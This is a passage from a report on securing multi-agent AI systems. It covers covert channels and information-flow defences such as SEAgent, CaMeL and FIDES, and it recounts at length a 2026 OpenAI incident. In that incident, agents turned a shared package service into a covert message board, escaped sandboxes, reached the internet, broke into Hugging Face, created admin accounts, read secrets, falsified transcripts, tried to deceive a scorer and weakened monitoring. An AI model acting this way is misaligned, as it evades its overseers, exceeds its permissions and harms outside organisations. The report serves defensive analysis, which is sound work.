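The rule is harder to apply to timing failures. When Fixer tried to write after its lock had expired, no text had gained any authority. The write violates a contract only if the contract requires the writer to still hold the lock. An operator who uses the five boundaries therefore has to add timing conditions to the contracts, such as requiring a current lock number, a matching hash or an active session.

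Jing and colleagues find that benchmarks for attacks from users or the environment are relatively mature. Work on isolation between agents, recovery of stored data and failures that cross boundaries is less systematic, and many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time. The survey proposes tests that record the first boundary violated, the later ones, the final damage and the disruption to normal work. The tests would also check whether information about a text's origin survives when an agent summarises it, and whether a system can recover after an attacker has corrupted its shared data. The survey includes no experiments that show whether sorting failures by boundary helps operators prevent them.

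## Shared services as unplanned channels between isolated agents

An operator can write a contract only for connections they know about. Agents sometimes find an unplanned channel, a way to pass information that the designers did not intend for communication. It usually runs through a shared service and can connect agents that the operator believed were completely separate.

### The confinement problem

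Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to anyone else. The customer can at least see when the results are wrong, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels: the program writes something that an outsider can read, either soon afterwards or much later. A file in its owner's directory is enough.
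- Legitimate channels: the program's owner has to receive some outputs, such as a bill, and the program can encode information in the amount.
- Covert channels: the program affects something that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Another program can detect the change by measuring how fast the system runs.

Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.

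Locks and rate limits can themselves become channels. In one of Lampson's examples, the system stops anyone from writing to a file while a program is reading it. A program with read-only access can then send a signal by keeping the file open or closing it, because an outsider can test whether the file is free. A lock on a row of the task table can be used the same way. If the company's agents shared one token bucket, Reader could signal Releaser by using up the permits or leaving them, because Releaser would notice whether its own calls had to wait.

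The lock and the rate limiter both work correctly in these cases. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. An operator therefore can't expect to find every channel by looking for bugs.

Lampson considered several rules for confining a program. One is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. This would be sufficient but is impractical, because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. A weaker rule is more useful for agents. If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the system must confine the called program too. The customer trusts a program if they believe it won't leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

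The customer has to decide what bills and system load an outsider will observe, even if the system must slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic to match. This can use a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson proposed limiting how much information the covert channels can carry, which takes fewer resources. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

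### How much a channel can carry

If an agent can choose among M values that another agent can tell apart, each write carries at most

log₂ M bits

A field with 8 allowed values carries 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A free-text name of 100 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, has 64¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ possible values and carries 600 bits, or 75 bytes.

The number of writes matters too. Suppose Fixer's token bucket from earlier limits its writes, starting with 50 permits and adding 2 each second.

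| | Field with 8 values | Free 100-character name |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one write | 3 bits | 600 bits |
| To send a 128-bit secret key | 43 writes, within one burst | 1 write |
| To send a 75-kilobyte program | 200,000 writes, about 28 hours | 1,000 writes, about 8 minutes |

A narrow field makes it much harder for agents to share software, but it barely delays the leak of a key. The calculation also covers only the value written to the field, and an agent can send more information through the timing of its writes or its choice of which row to change.

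Access meant for reading or installing may still let an agent write. A package mirror often saves a copy of a package the first time someone requests it, so an agent's request can change what the mirror holds. Any agent that can list the mirror's contents can see the change. Before letting agents install packages, an operator should find out what other agents can see about each installation and how freely an agent can choose the names they see.

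### Separate containers and one package service

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 tested a layered design with tens of thousands of agents. According to OpenAI, each training or evaluation run had its own container, with a command line and other tools, and separate controls on its network access. The containers installed software from an internal package service, similar to the company's package mirror. This service had its own internet access. Some runs could also read web pages through a cache with centrally set rules, while others were supposed to have no internet access.

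According to Greenblatt, OpenAI meant to isolate these agents fully from one another. It applied Lampson's confinement to the containers but not to the package service they called. Many runs used the same credential for that service, and agents could see what others were installing. Greenblatt adds that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart, and that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages.

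Most of the later events happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a program through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

### From a note to a message board

The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the package service in 2026 dates from 20 April. In a training task on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't reach, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the documents through the package service and failed, but accidentally left a file there.

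On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, agents exploring the service found such notes and began adding their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, partly using information from these notes, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. The service had become a confused deputy, making requests on the agents' behalf with its own network access.

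OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem several times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
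| 5 July | The service had failed late on 4 July under heavy agent traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the service | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |

The responders on 27 June largely understood what was happening, so better detection alone wouldn't have changed the outcome. OpenAI had no rule that treated communication between isolated runs as an emergency. It acknowledges that even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

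This probably explains why the repair was incomplete. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. These were sensible measures against an intruder with stolen administrator rights, but an agent could still create a name that another agent could read.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they had a new message board that stored messages in names instead of files. Each name could hold only a sentence or two, so agents split longer files across hundreds or thousands of entries. The board eventually held about 1.2 million entries, which Greenblatt traces to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

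The repair also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of this activity while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available, so its agents may have started the July runs with a tendency to look for both.

### The intrusion and its detection

On 9 July, two agents separately escaped their sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. The second then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt but did not stop the agent from getting out through the package service.

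The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrative access across several clusters. They posted credentials and methods that worked on the board as they went, so the earlier calculation for agents that share what they learn applies here.

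Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own systems and at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which helped connect the two investigations. OpenAI then disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

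One of the runs on 19 July used a different internal model. Its agents found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service, and used them to regain administrator access. That day, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

### What the agents did with the channel

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cybersecurity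 safeguards.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, often through other agents. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because others could use the results. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this, so the channel affected the agents' choices as well as their knowledge.

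The evidence has several gaps:

- The investigators reviewed very little from before 7 July and nothing the agents did after 13 July.
- Their copy of the messages came from one part of the package service. OpenAI estimates that this part held at least 95 per cent of the agents' communication through the service.
- Many transcripts lacked some of an agent's actions, and in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases that the investigators found were small tests.
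- Many transcripts were millions of text tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the incident. They caught mistakes in its work and expect that others remain.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, and the investigators didn't check the company's own report. The message counts are based partly on stored data, so they are more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' aims. Moderate errors in the counts wouldn't change the conclusion that isolation failed for a large number of agents.

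OpenAI reports that the agents attacked another company because they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but Greenblatt concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

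#### Impossible tasks

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because an agent that can't finish its task has longer to explore. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer.

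The scoring may have added to the problem. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a second-hand account of an October article in Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who found that an agent received the same failing score whether it admitted that it couldn't solve a task or the scorer caught it cheating. An agent with an impossible task would have had nothing to lose by cheating.

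Operators can reduce the number of agents looking for a way out by checking beforehand that tasks are possible. This is difficult for ExploitGym, which estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Only 22 per cent remain unsolved by any model, perhaps because models solved some of these programs in unintended ways. Removing impossible tasks also does nothing about an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

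### How much the repairs help

OpenAI now requires research workloads to run in small virtual machines. These should make it harder for an agent to take over the machine running its sandbox, as two did on 9 July. They wouldn't have prevented the message board, because agents could use it from inside an intact container with the permissions they already had.

OpenAI is also adding two separate network controls for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. If an agent disables one, the other can still block it. On 9 July, however, the existing control blocked the direct connection, so another control on the same route would have made no difference.

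A more important change is that high-risk workloads are no longer allowed transitive internet access, which is access through another service. This is close to Lampson's rule that a confined program may call an untrusted program only if the system confines that program too. To enforce this ban, OpenAI has to keep track of what every service within an agent's reach can itself reach. The company is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

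Removing the package service is the most certain repair. In the research environment, this eliminated the message board, the shared credential and the main route to the internet at once. But agents still need software. An operator can install packages in the sandbox image beforehand, or give each run its own read-only copy of the mirror, so that no run can see what another has done. Both options take more storage, and an agent can't get a package that nobody anticipated.

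Removing one service leaves channels through others open. OpenAI still lets some research workloads use a web cache, and in May agents used such a cache to write to Hugging Face. Agents linked to OpenAI also used a public German-language wiki as a message board in May and June, leaving at least 15,000 posts even though they were supposed to have read-only web access, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected*.

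#### Monitoring and shutdown

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to the reasoning that models write before they act. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the system finds something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but detecting a known incident is easier than recognising a new one. The rule about pausing may matter more. On 27 June, it would have required the responders to pause the run when they couldn't show that the alert was harmless, instead of letting the run continue by default.

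Monitoring also has to be outside the agents' control. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two cases in which agents weakened monitoring because they misread routine coding instructions as permission to do so.

Faster shutdown should help too. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the stored secrets and took over a machine that hosted the package service. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every run of a given kind at once and to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert. False alarms will sometimes interrupt useful research, but losing an evaluation does far less harm than another break-in.

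It is too early to judge the repairs by their results. Financiarul also cites Fortune's count of more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories reportedly left their environments and attacked outside organisations. That count includes the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't show how well the repairs have worked.

### Whether an approved channel would help

The first deliberate note on the package service was a request for a missing file. If agents improvise channels because they need something, an approved channel might give them less reason to do so. The operator could monitor it, limit message size and record who sent each message. The Thoughtworks engineers' agents had shown a similar need when they turned a code repository into a blackboard without being told to.

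An approved channel might also help staff detect problems. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automatic scorer. Because the agents wrote openly, they might have discussed the same plans on a channel that staff already monitored.

OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an approved tool, which lets an agent start a few sub-agents and divide a task among them. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication began when the models generalised from this training, in which collaboration helped, to settings where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases during training, an agent left notes in a shared system, often just as a memory aid. Other agents found them, inferred that they weren't alone and began to cooperate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised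 communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI hadn't meant agents to share, became much more common.

This explanation comes from a review of past runs rather than a controlled test. A stronger test would train a comparable model without the collaboration tool and compare how often each model improvises. The explanation also concerns what models learn in training, and offering them a channel while they work may have a different effect. The agents in the incident had learned to collaborate through an approved tool and then had to work without it, so they might have improvised less if they had kept it.

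An approved channel can also replace an improvised one for things that agents have permission to share, such as a public file. But by July, the board's main subject was ways to cheat. Agents that want to exchange those, or stolen credentials, still have a reason to avoid an approved channel, at least if the operator enforces its rules. Without enforcement, the approved channel only makes such exchanges easier.

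In an evaluation, a channel between agents also spoils the result, because the operator wants to know what each agent can do alone. It seems better to give each agent a channel to the operator, so that the agent could report a missing file or a task that looks impossible, and the operator could check. This would have answered the request of 12 May and would suit many of the tasks that dominated the board in July. An honest report has to score better than an attempt to cheat, but not so well that agents call every difficult task impossible.

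The company's three agents need an approved channel anyway, but the operator still has to treat every other shared service as a possible route between them. OpenAI plans to train its agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which might reduce the side effect while keeping the benefits of collaboration. An operator could test this by leaving a stray note in an isolated copy of a shared service and counting how many agents answer it when an approved channel is available and when it isn't.

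## Carrying one policy across all the layers

OpenAI's ban on transitive internet access applies to a whole chain of services. Researchers have proposed doing the same for data and permissions, with one policy that applies from the sandbox through the task table and the message service to the outside call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares ordinary access control to a gate, because it only allows or denies an agent's request for a tool. Information-flow control instead marks data and checks the marks wherever the data goes. The paper recommends using it alongside least privilege.

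### Labels and how they combine

A label is a mark on data that records how far its source is trusted or who may see it, and that stays with the data as it moves. When an agent makes something from several inputs, the output is no more trusted than its least trusted input and no less secret than its most secret one. If input i has trust level tᵢ and secrecy level sᵢ, the output's levels are

t = min(t₁, …, tₙ) and s = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

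The rule is cautious. Any text in a model's context may influence what it writes, so the output inherits the labels of everything the model read, including text that did not affect the output.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can use lists of people instead of levels. A text based on two documents may go only to people on both documents' reader lists, and anyone who could have written to either document counts as a possible author of the text. If Reader and Fixer may see one document, and Fixer and Releaser another, only Fixer may see a text based on both.

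FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. A consequential action must depend only on trusted data, and everyone who will receive data through the call must be on that data's list of readers. The operator can relax the first rule for part of a call, for example by letting the text of a message, but not the recipient's address, come from the web.

For the company, every layer has to preserve the labels:

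- In the sandbox, a system such as *ActPlane* (2026) can mark processes, files and connections. A process that reads a marked file gets the mark, and so does anything it writes.
- In the task table, each row has a label that the gateway sets and agents can't edit.
- In the message service, the gateway gives each message the combined label of what the sender has read.
- Before an outside call, the gateway compares the data's label with what the destination may receive. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes this comparison for transfers in general, including writes to an agent's memory.

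### From a bug report to a refused release

Suppose again that a stranger, in a report on the date bug, asks whoever prepares the release to describe all other open bugs. The company treats its agents' instructions and its published source code as trusted and public. Row 58 describes an unfixed security flaw and is for the company only.

| Step | Result | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
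| A stranger posts a report | The report | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Reader summarises it | Row 41 | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Fixer reads row 41 and the source code | The code change | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Releaser reads rows 41 and 58 | The release notes | Untrusted | The company |
| Releaser asks to publish the change and the notes | Refusal | Publishing requires trusted data | Publishing reaches everyone |

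The gateway refuses for two reasons. The change and the notes both depend on a stranger's text, and the notes also depend on a row that outsiders aren't allowed to see. The gateway doesn't have to detect the injected sentence to refuse.

The trust rule would also block every legitimate fix for a bug that an outsider reported, so the company needs two kinds of exception: endorsement, which raises the trust level of specific data, and declassification, which lets more people see it. The operator can endorse one commit after reviewing it. The person handling the security flaw would have to declassify row 58, and should refuse. A new session can then write the notes from row 41 alone, and the operator reads them along with the commit.

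None of the agents may approve an exception, because each has read the stranger's text or something based on it. *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for teams of agents, similarly doesn't let a model's explanation clear a label. Passing the tests isn't enough to justify an exception either, since an injected change may do harm that the tests don't cover.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable permission to do one thing to one object, such as attaching a change to row 41. Its holder can pass on the same permission or a narrower one, but can't widen it. The writable reference that would have protected Hardy's billing file is a capability.

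The gateway can make capabilities unforgeable by keeping the permissions in its own table and giving each session only numbers that refer to them. A number copied from another session then has no effect. To let Tester read row 41, Fixer requests that the gateway create a read-only capability for Tester's session. The new capability follows the same narrowing rule as delegation.

| | Capability | Label |
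|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | A session | Data |
| Settles | What the session may do to an object | Where the data came from and who may see it |
| When passed on | Stays the same or narrows | Spreads to everything made from the data |
| Doesn't stop | Harmful data in a permitted action | A mistaken action based on trusted data |

The company needs both capabilities and labels. Releaser's capability to publish doesn't depend on what the notes contain, so only a label can stop the leak from row 58. But if Fixer misreads a trusted instruction and tries to delete row 57, the labels allow it, and the deletion fails only because Fixer has no capability for that row.

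### The January 2026 framework

SEAgent, which an earlier section mentioned for its graph of interactions, uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central policy decides what agents may do and the agents can't change it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The operator labels each tool with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trusted and private. Agents and document databases get simpler labels.
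2. While the agents work, SEAgent adds every tool call and message to a graph.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a forbidden path. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even through other agents.
4. SEAgent allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

The researchers tested SEAgent on two benchmarks in which one agent reads data containing injected instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as email, banking and travel, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, they succeeded 7 to 80 per cent of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the attack, and again never against SEAgent. Only 0.82 per cent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT, but when poisoned documents reached its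 central hub, between 43 and 55 per cent of attacks succeeded.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. On a rewritten version of the API-Bank benchmark, it made the right tool calls more often than the unprotected agent in tasks with one tool or at least three, but less often in tasks with two (71 against 79 per cent). It raised only two false alarms. On the original version, which also used SEAgent's memory system, average accuracy fell from 73 to 68 per cent and each case took between 3 and 6 seconds instead of about 2. The policy check took less than 6 milliseconds on average, so it accounted for little of the delay.

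There is much less evidence for teams of agents. In one demonstration, a malicious web-browsing agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call. The researchers also ran teams of five and nine agents on mortgage and travel tasks, but they didn't label the tools or enforce the policy, so those runs measured SEAgent's overhead and not how well it protects.

SEAgent also gives each tool or database one fixed label, which doesn't suit the company's task table. If the whole table is labeled untrusted, SEAgent's database rules would block Fixer from using any tool above low sensitivity after it reads a row. If the table is labeled trusted, the stranger's text passes unchecked. Labeling each row would at least separate strangers' reports from tasks the operator wrote.

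### CaMeL, alone and in a team

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, separates an agent's plan from the data the agent reads. One model writes a short program from the user's request before it reads any data. A second model, which has no tools, handles tasks such as summarising an untrusted document. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which sources, and can check a policy before each tool call. Injected text can change a value or affect which planned branch runs, but it can't add a step. CaMeL calls the marks it puts on values "capabilities", though they work more like the labels described here.

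A harmful value can still do damage. Ji and colleagues asked CaMeL to give the user's daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL followed the correct plan, but an injection in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. CaMeL's data policies are meant to stop attacks like this, so protection depends on whether the operator has written a suitable policy.

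Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Shumailov, found another gap when several CaMeL agents worked together (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A coordinating agent put text from a database into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's instruction, so the injected part of the text became part of the plan. The same could happen if Fixer copied row 41 into a message to Tester.

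Multi-CaMeL splits each request into two fields. The instruction field can't depend on any tool's output. All tool output goes into the data field, where it keeps its marks and the receiving agent's planning model can't read it.

To test it, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each setup. They separately measured the effect on ordinary work, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark.

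| Protection | Average attack success | Change in tasks completed, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 per cent | |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2 per cent | −21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0 per cent | −24.8 points |

The two strongest models scored about 14 points lower with multi-CaMeL. Many of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, which would be a serious problem for Reader, whose next step depends on what a report contains. Two older models account for most of the average attack success rate without protection. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might.

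*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which the attacks adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary work on four of the five models. Some of the researchers had developed rival defences, so their finding that CaMeL protects well is more persuasive than their finding about how much ordinary work it loses.

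| Test | Several agents | Store shared between agents | Data policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES on AgentDojo | No | No | Yes |
| SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo | No | No | Yes |
| SEAgent and the smart lock | Yes, one demonstration | No | Yes |
| SEAgent on travel and mortgage tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-CaMeL | Yes | No | No, only the separation of plan and data |

None of these tests combines several agents, a shared store and enforced data labels, as the company does. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared stores and message queues to future work.

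### When labels accumulate

The combination rule never makes data more trusted or less secret, so a long-running agent may end up with a label that permits almost nothing. *SPA* (2026) reports that with label checks on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. About half of the trials ended in a refusal, typically because the agent tried to pass an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input.

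*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates the problem without a language model. Each simulated agent kept the label of everything it handled, and nothing could lower that label. Using more agents helped because each had a separate context. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, as did linking agents directly, since data passing through an intermediate agent marks that agent too. But linking every pair of agents creates 10 links to monitor with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent the loss entirely.

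The company already separates its agents by task. Its gateway has no context of its own and can label each message separately, so it doesn't have to accumulate labels as the intermediate agents in the simulation did. But Fixer becomes untrusted as soon as it reads a stranger's report, so the company needs a safe way to relax labels.

FIDES does this by keeping untrusted results in variables that its planning model can't read. A second model can answer a question about a variable in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and the operator can accept that much influence from an untrusted source. In the researchers' tests with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when the policy was enforced, and 6.3 per cent fewer when the checks were off. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

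*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. A policy using these estimates stopped all 34 attack calls. The method kept the label in almost all attack cases, so it occasionally loses a label that matters.

*APPA* (2026) gives agents ways to recover after a refusal. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2 and 76.7 per cent of their tasks. In one comparison, FIDES completed at most 45.0 per cent, against at least 69.2 per cent for APPA. Versions without enforcement completed between 90.0 and 92.5 per cent, but let 30 to 40 per cent of attacks succeed. These results, which come from the developers themselves, suggest that recovery lets agents complete many, though not all, of the tasks that enforcement would otherwise stop.

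### When approvals become routine

Each exception adds another approval for an operator who may already have stopped reading them carefully. Costa and colleagues list this fatigue as a weakness of defences that rely on confirmation prompts. SEAgent's prompts can make the problem permanent because they include an option to always allow the same pattern. If the operator chose that option even once for a release based on a stranger's report, later releases of the same kind would go through without review.

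The company can reduce prompts by asking for approval only when data would leave its control or an action is irreversible. If Fixer handles three or four bugs a day and makes 100 lookups for each, approving every lookup would mean 300 to 400 prompts a day, while approving each release would mean one. The approval should apply only to the exact contents the operator saw, with no option to make it permanent.

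People may still not read prompts carefully when there are fewer of them. The tests of SEAgent can't show whether they would, because every rule that Ji and colleagues tested denies a call instead of asking a person to approve it.

### When a service drops the labels

A service that doesn't support labels can return a stranger's text without any record of where it came from, and the outside API, git and the package mirror may all do this. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that labels can also be lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs. Even CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency. For example, if a program sets a row's priority to "high" only when a stranger's report mentions a crash, the priority may keep a trusted label even though the report determined it.

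The safest option is a gateway that treats anything without a label as untrusted, restricts who may see it, and never relies on a model to carry a label forward. *AgentKernel* (2026) takes a similar approach to memory, which stays private to one agent unless someone explicitly authorises sharing. A strict default causes more refusals, because it also restricts harmless unlabelled data from old services. SEAgent avoids those refusals by allowing any call that matches no rule, but this also lets through calls that the operator forgot to write a rule for.

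A strict default works only for data that passes through the gateway. If agents can leave notes in a package mirror and read them directly, as they did at OpenAI, the gateway cannot label those notes. The sandbox could cover part of this gap by marking everything a process reads from the mirror as untrusted.

### Timing and metadata

Labels follow the contents of data, but an outsider can also learn from what an agent does and when. An unscheduled release may suggest a security fix even if the release notes reveal nothing about it. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data doesn't flow directly to outsiders. Their guarantee doesn't cover what someone can infer from the order of tool calls, and their model leaves out timing and network packet sizes. They rejected a stronger property as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after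 using a tool that may read secrets.

Refusals can leak information too. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a criticism of CaMeL's original version, which retried failed plans. Whether a policy refuses can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts may reveal something about that data. The gateway can give the agent only a general refusal and show the reason to the operator, but the agent will then find it harder to recover. Publishing on a fixed schedule would hide some of the timing but would delay urgent fixes. As with other covert channels, the company has to decide how much leakage it can accept.

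### The gateway's order of checks

These rules bind Releaser only if the gateway holds the publishing credential. In the original design, Releaser holds it and could publish without asking. Suppose the credential has been moved to the gateway, and Releaser asks to publish version 2.4, which contains the fix for row 41 and notes based only on that row.

| | Check | Result for this request |
|---|---|---|
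| 1 | Is Releaser within its general rate limit? | Yes |
| 2 | Does the request come from a Releaser session that nobody has stopped? | Yes |
| 3 | Does the request fit the schema? | Yes, it gives a row, a version, a commit hash and the notes |
| 4 | Does the session have a capability to publish version 2.4? | Yes |
| 5 | Do the current facts allow a release? | Yes, the fix is done and the lookup finds no known vulnerability |
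| 6 | Do the labels allow it? | Anyone may read the data, but it is untrusted |
| 7 | Has the operator endorsed exactly this commit, these notes and the build's other inputs? | Not yet, so the gateway holds the request and asks |
| 8 | Is a release left in today's quota? | Yes, and the gateway reserves it |
| 9 | Do the earlier answers still hold? | Yes, so the gateway publishes |

The quick checks come first, so a flood of bad requests can't tie up the database or the operator. The labels come before the approval because they determine whether the request needs one and what the operator has to look at. Here the operator sees the commit, the notes and the stranger's original report, not just Releaser's description of them. The gateway reserves the release only after the approval, so a request that the operator rejects can't use up the day's quota.

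The ninth check matters because the operator may take an hour to answer. If someone stops Releaser's session during that hour, the gateway cancels the request even though the operator has approved it. If the vulnerability lookup now reports a flaw in one of the packages, the gateway refuses to publish, and Fixer has to prepare a new commit for the operator to review.
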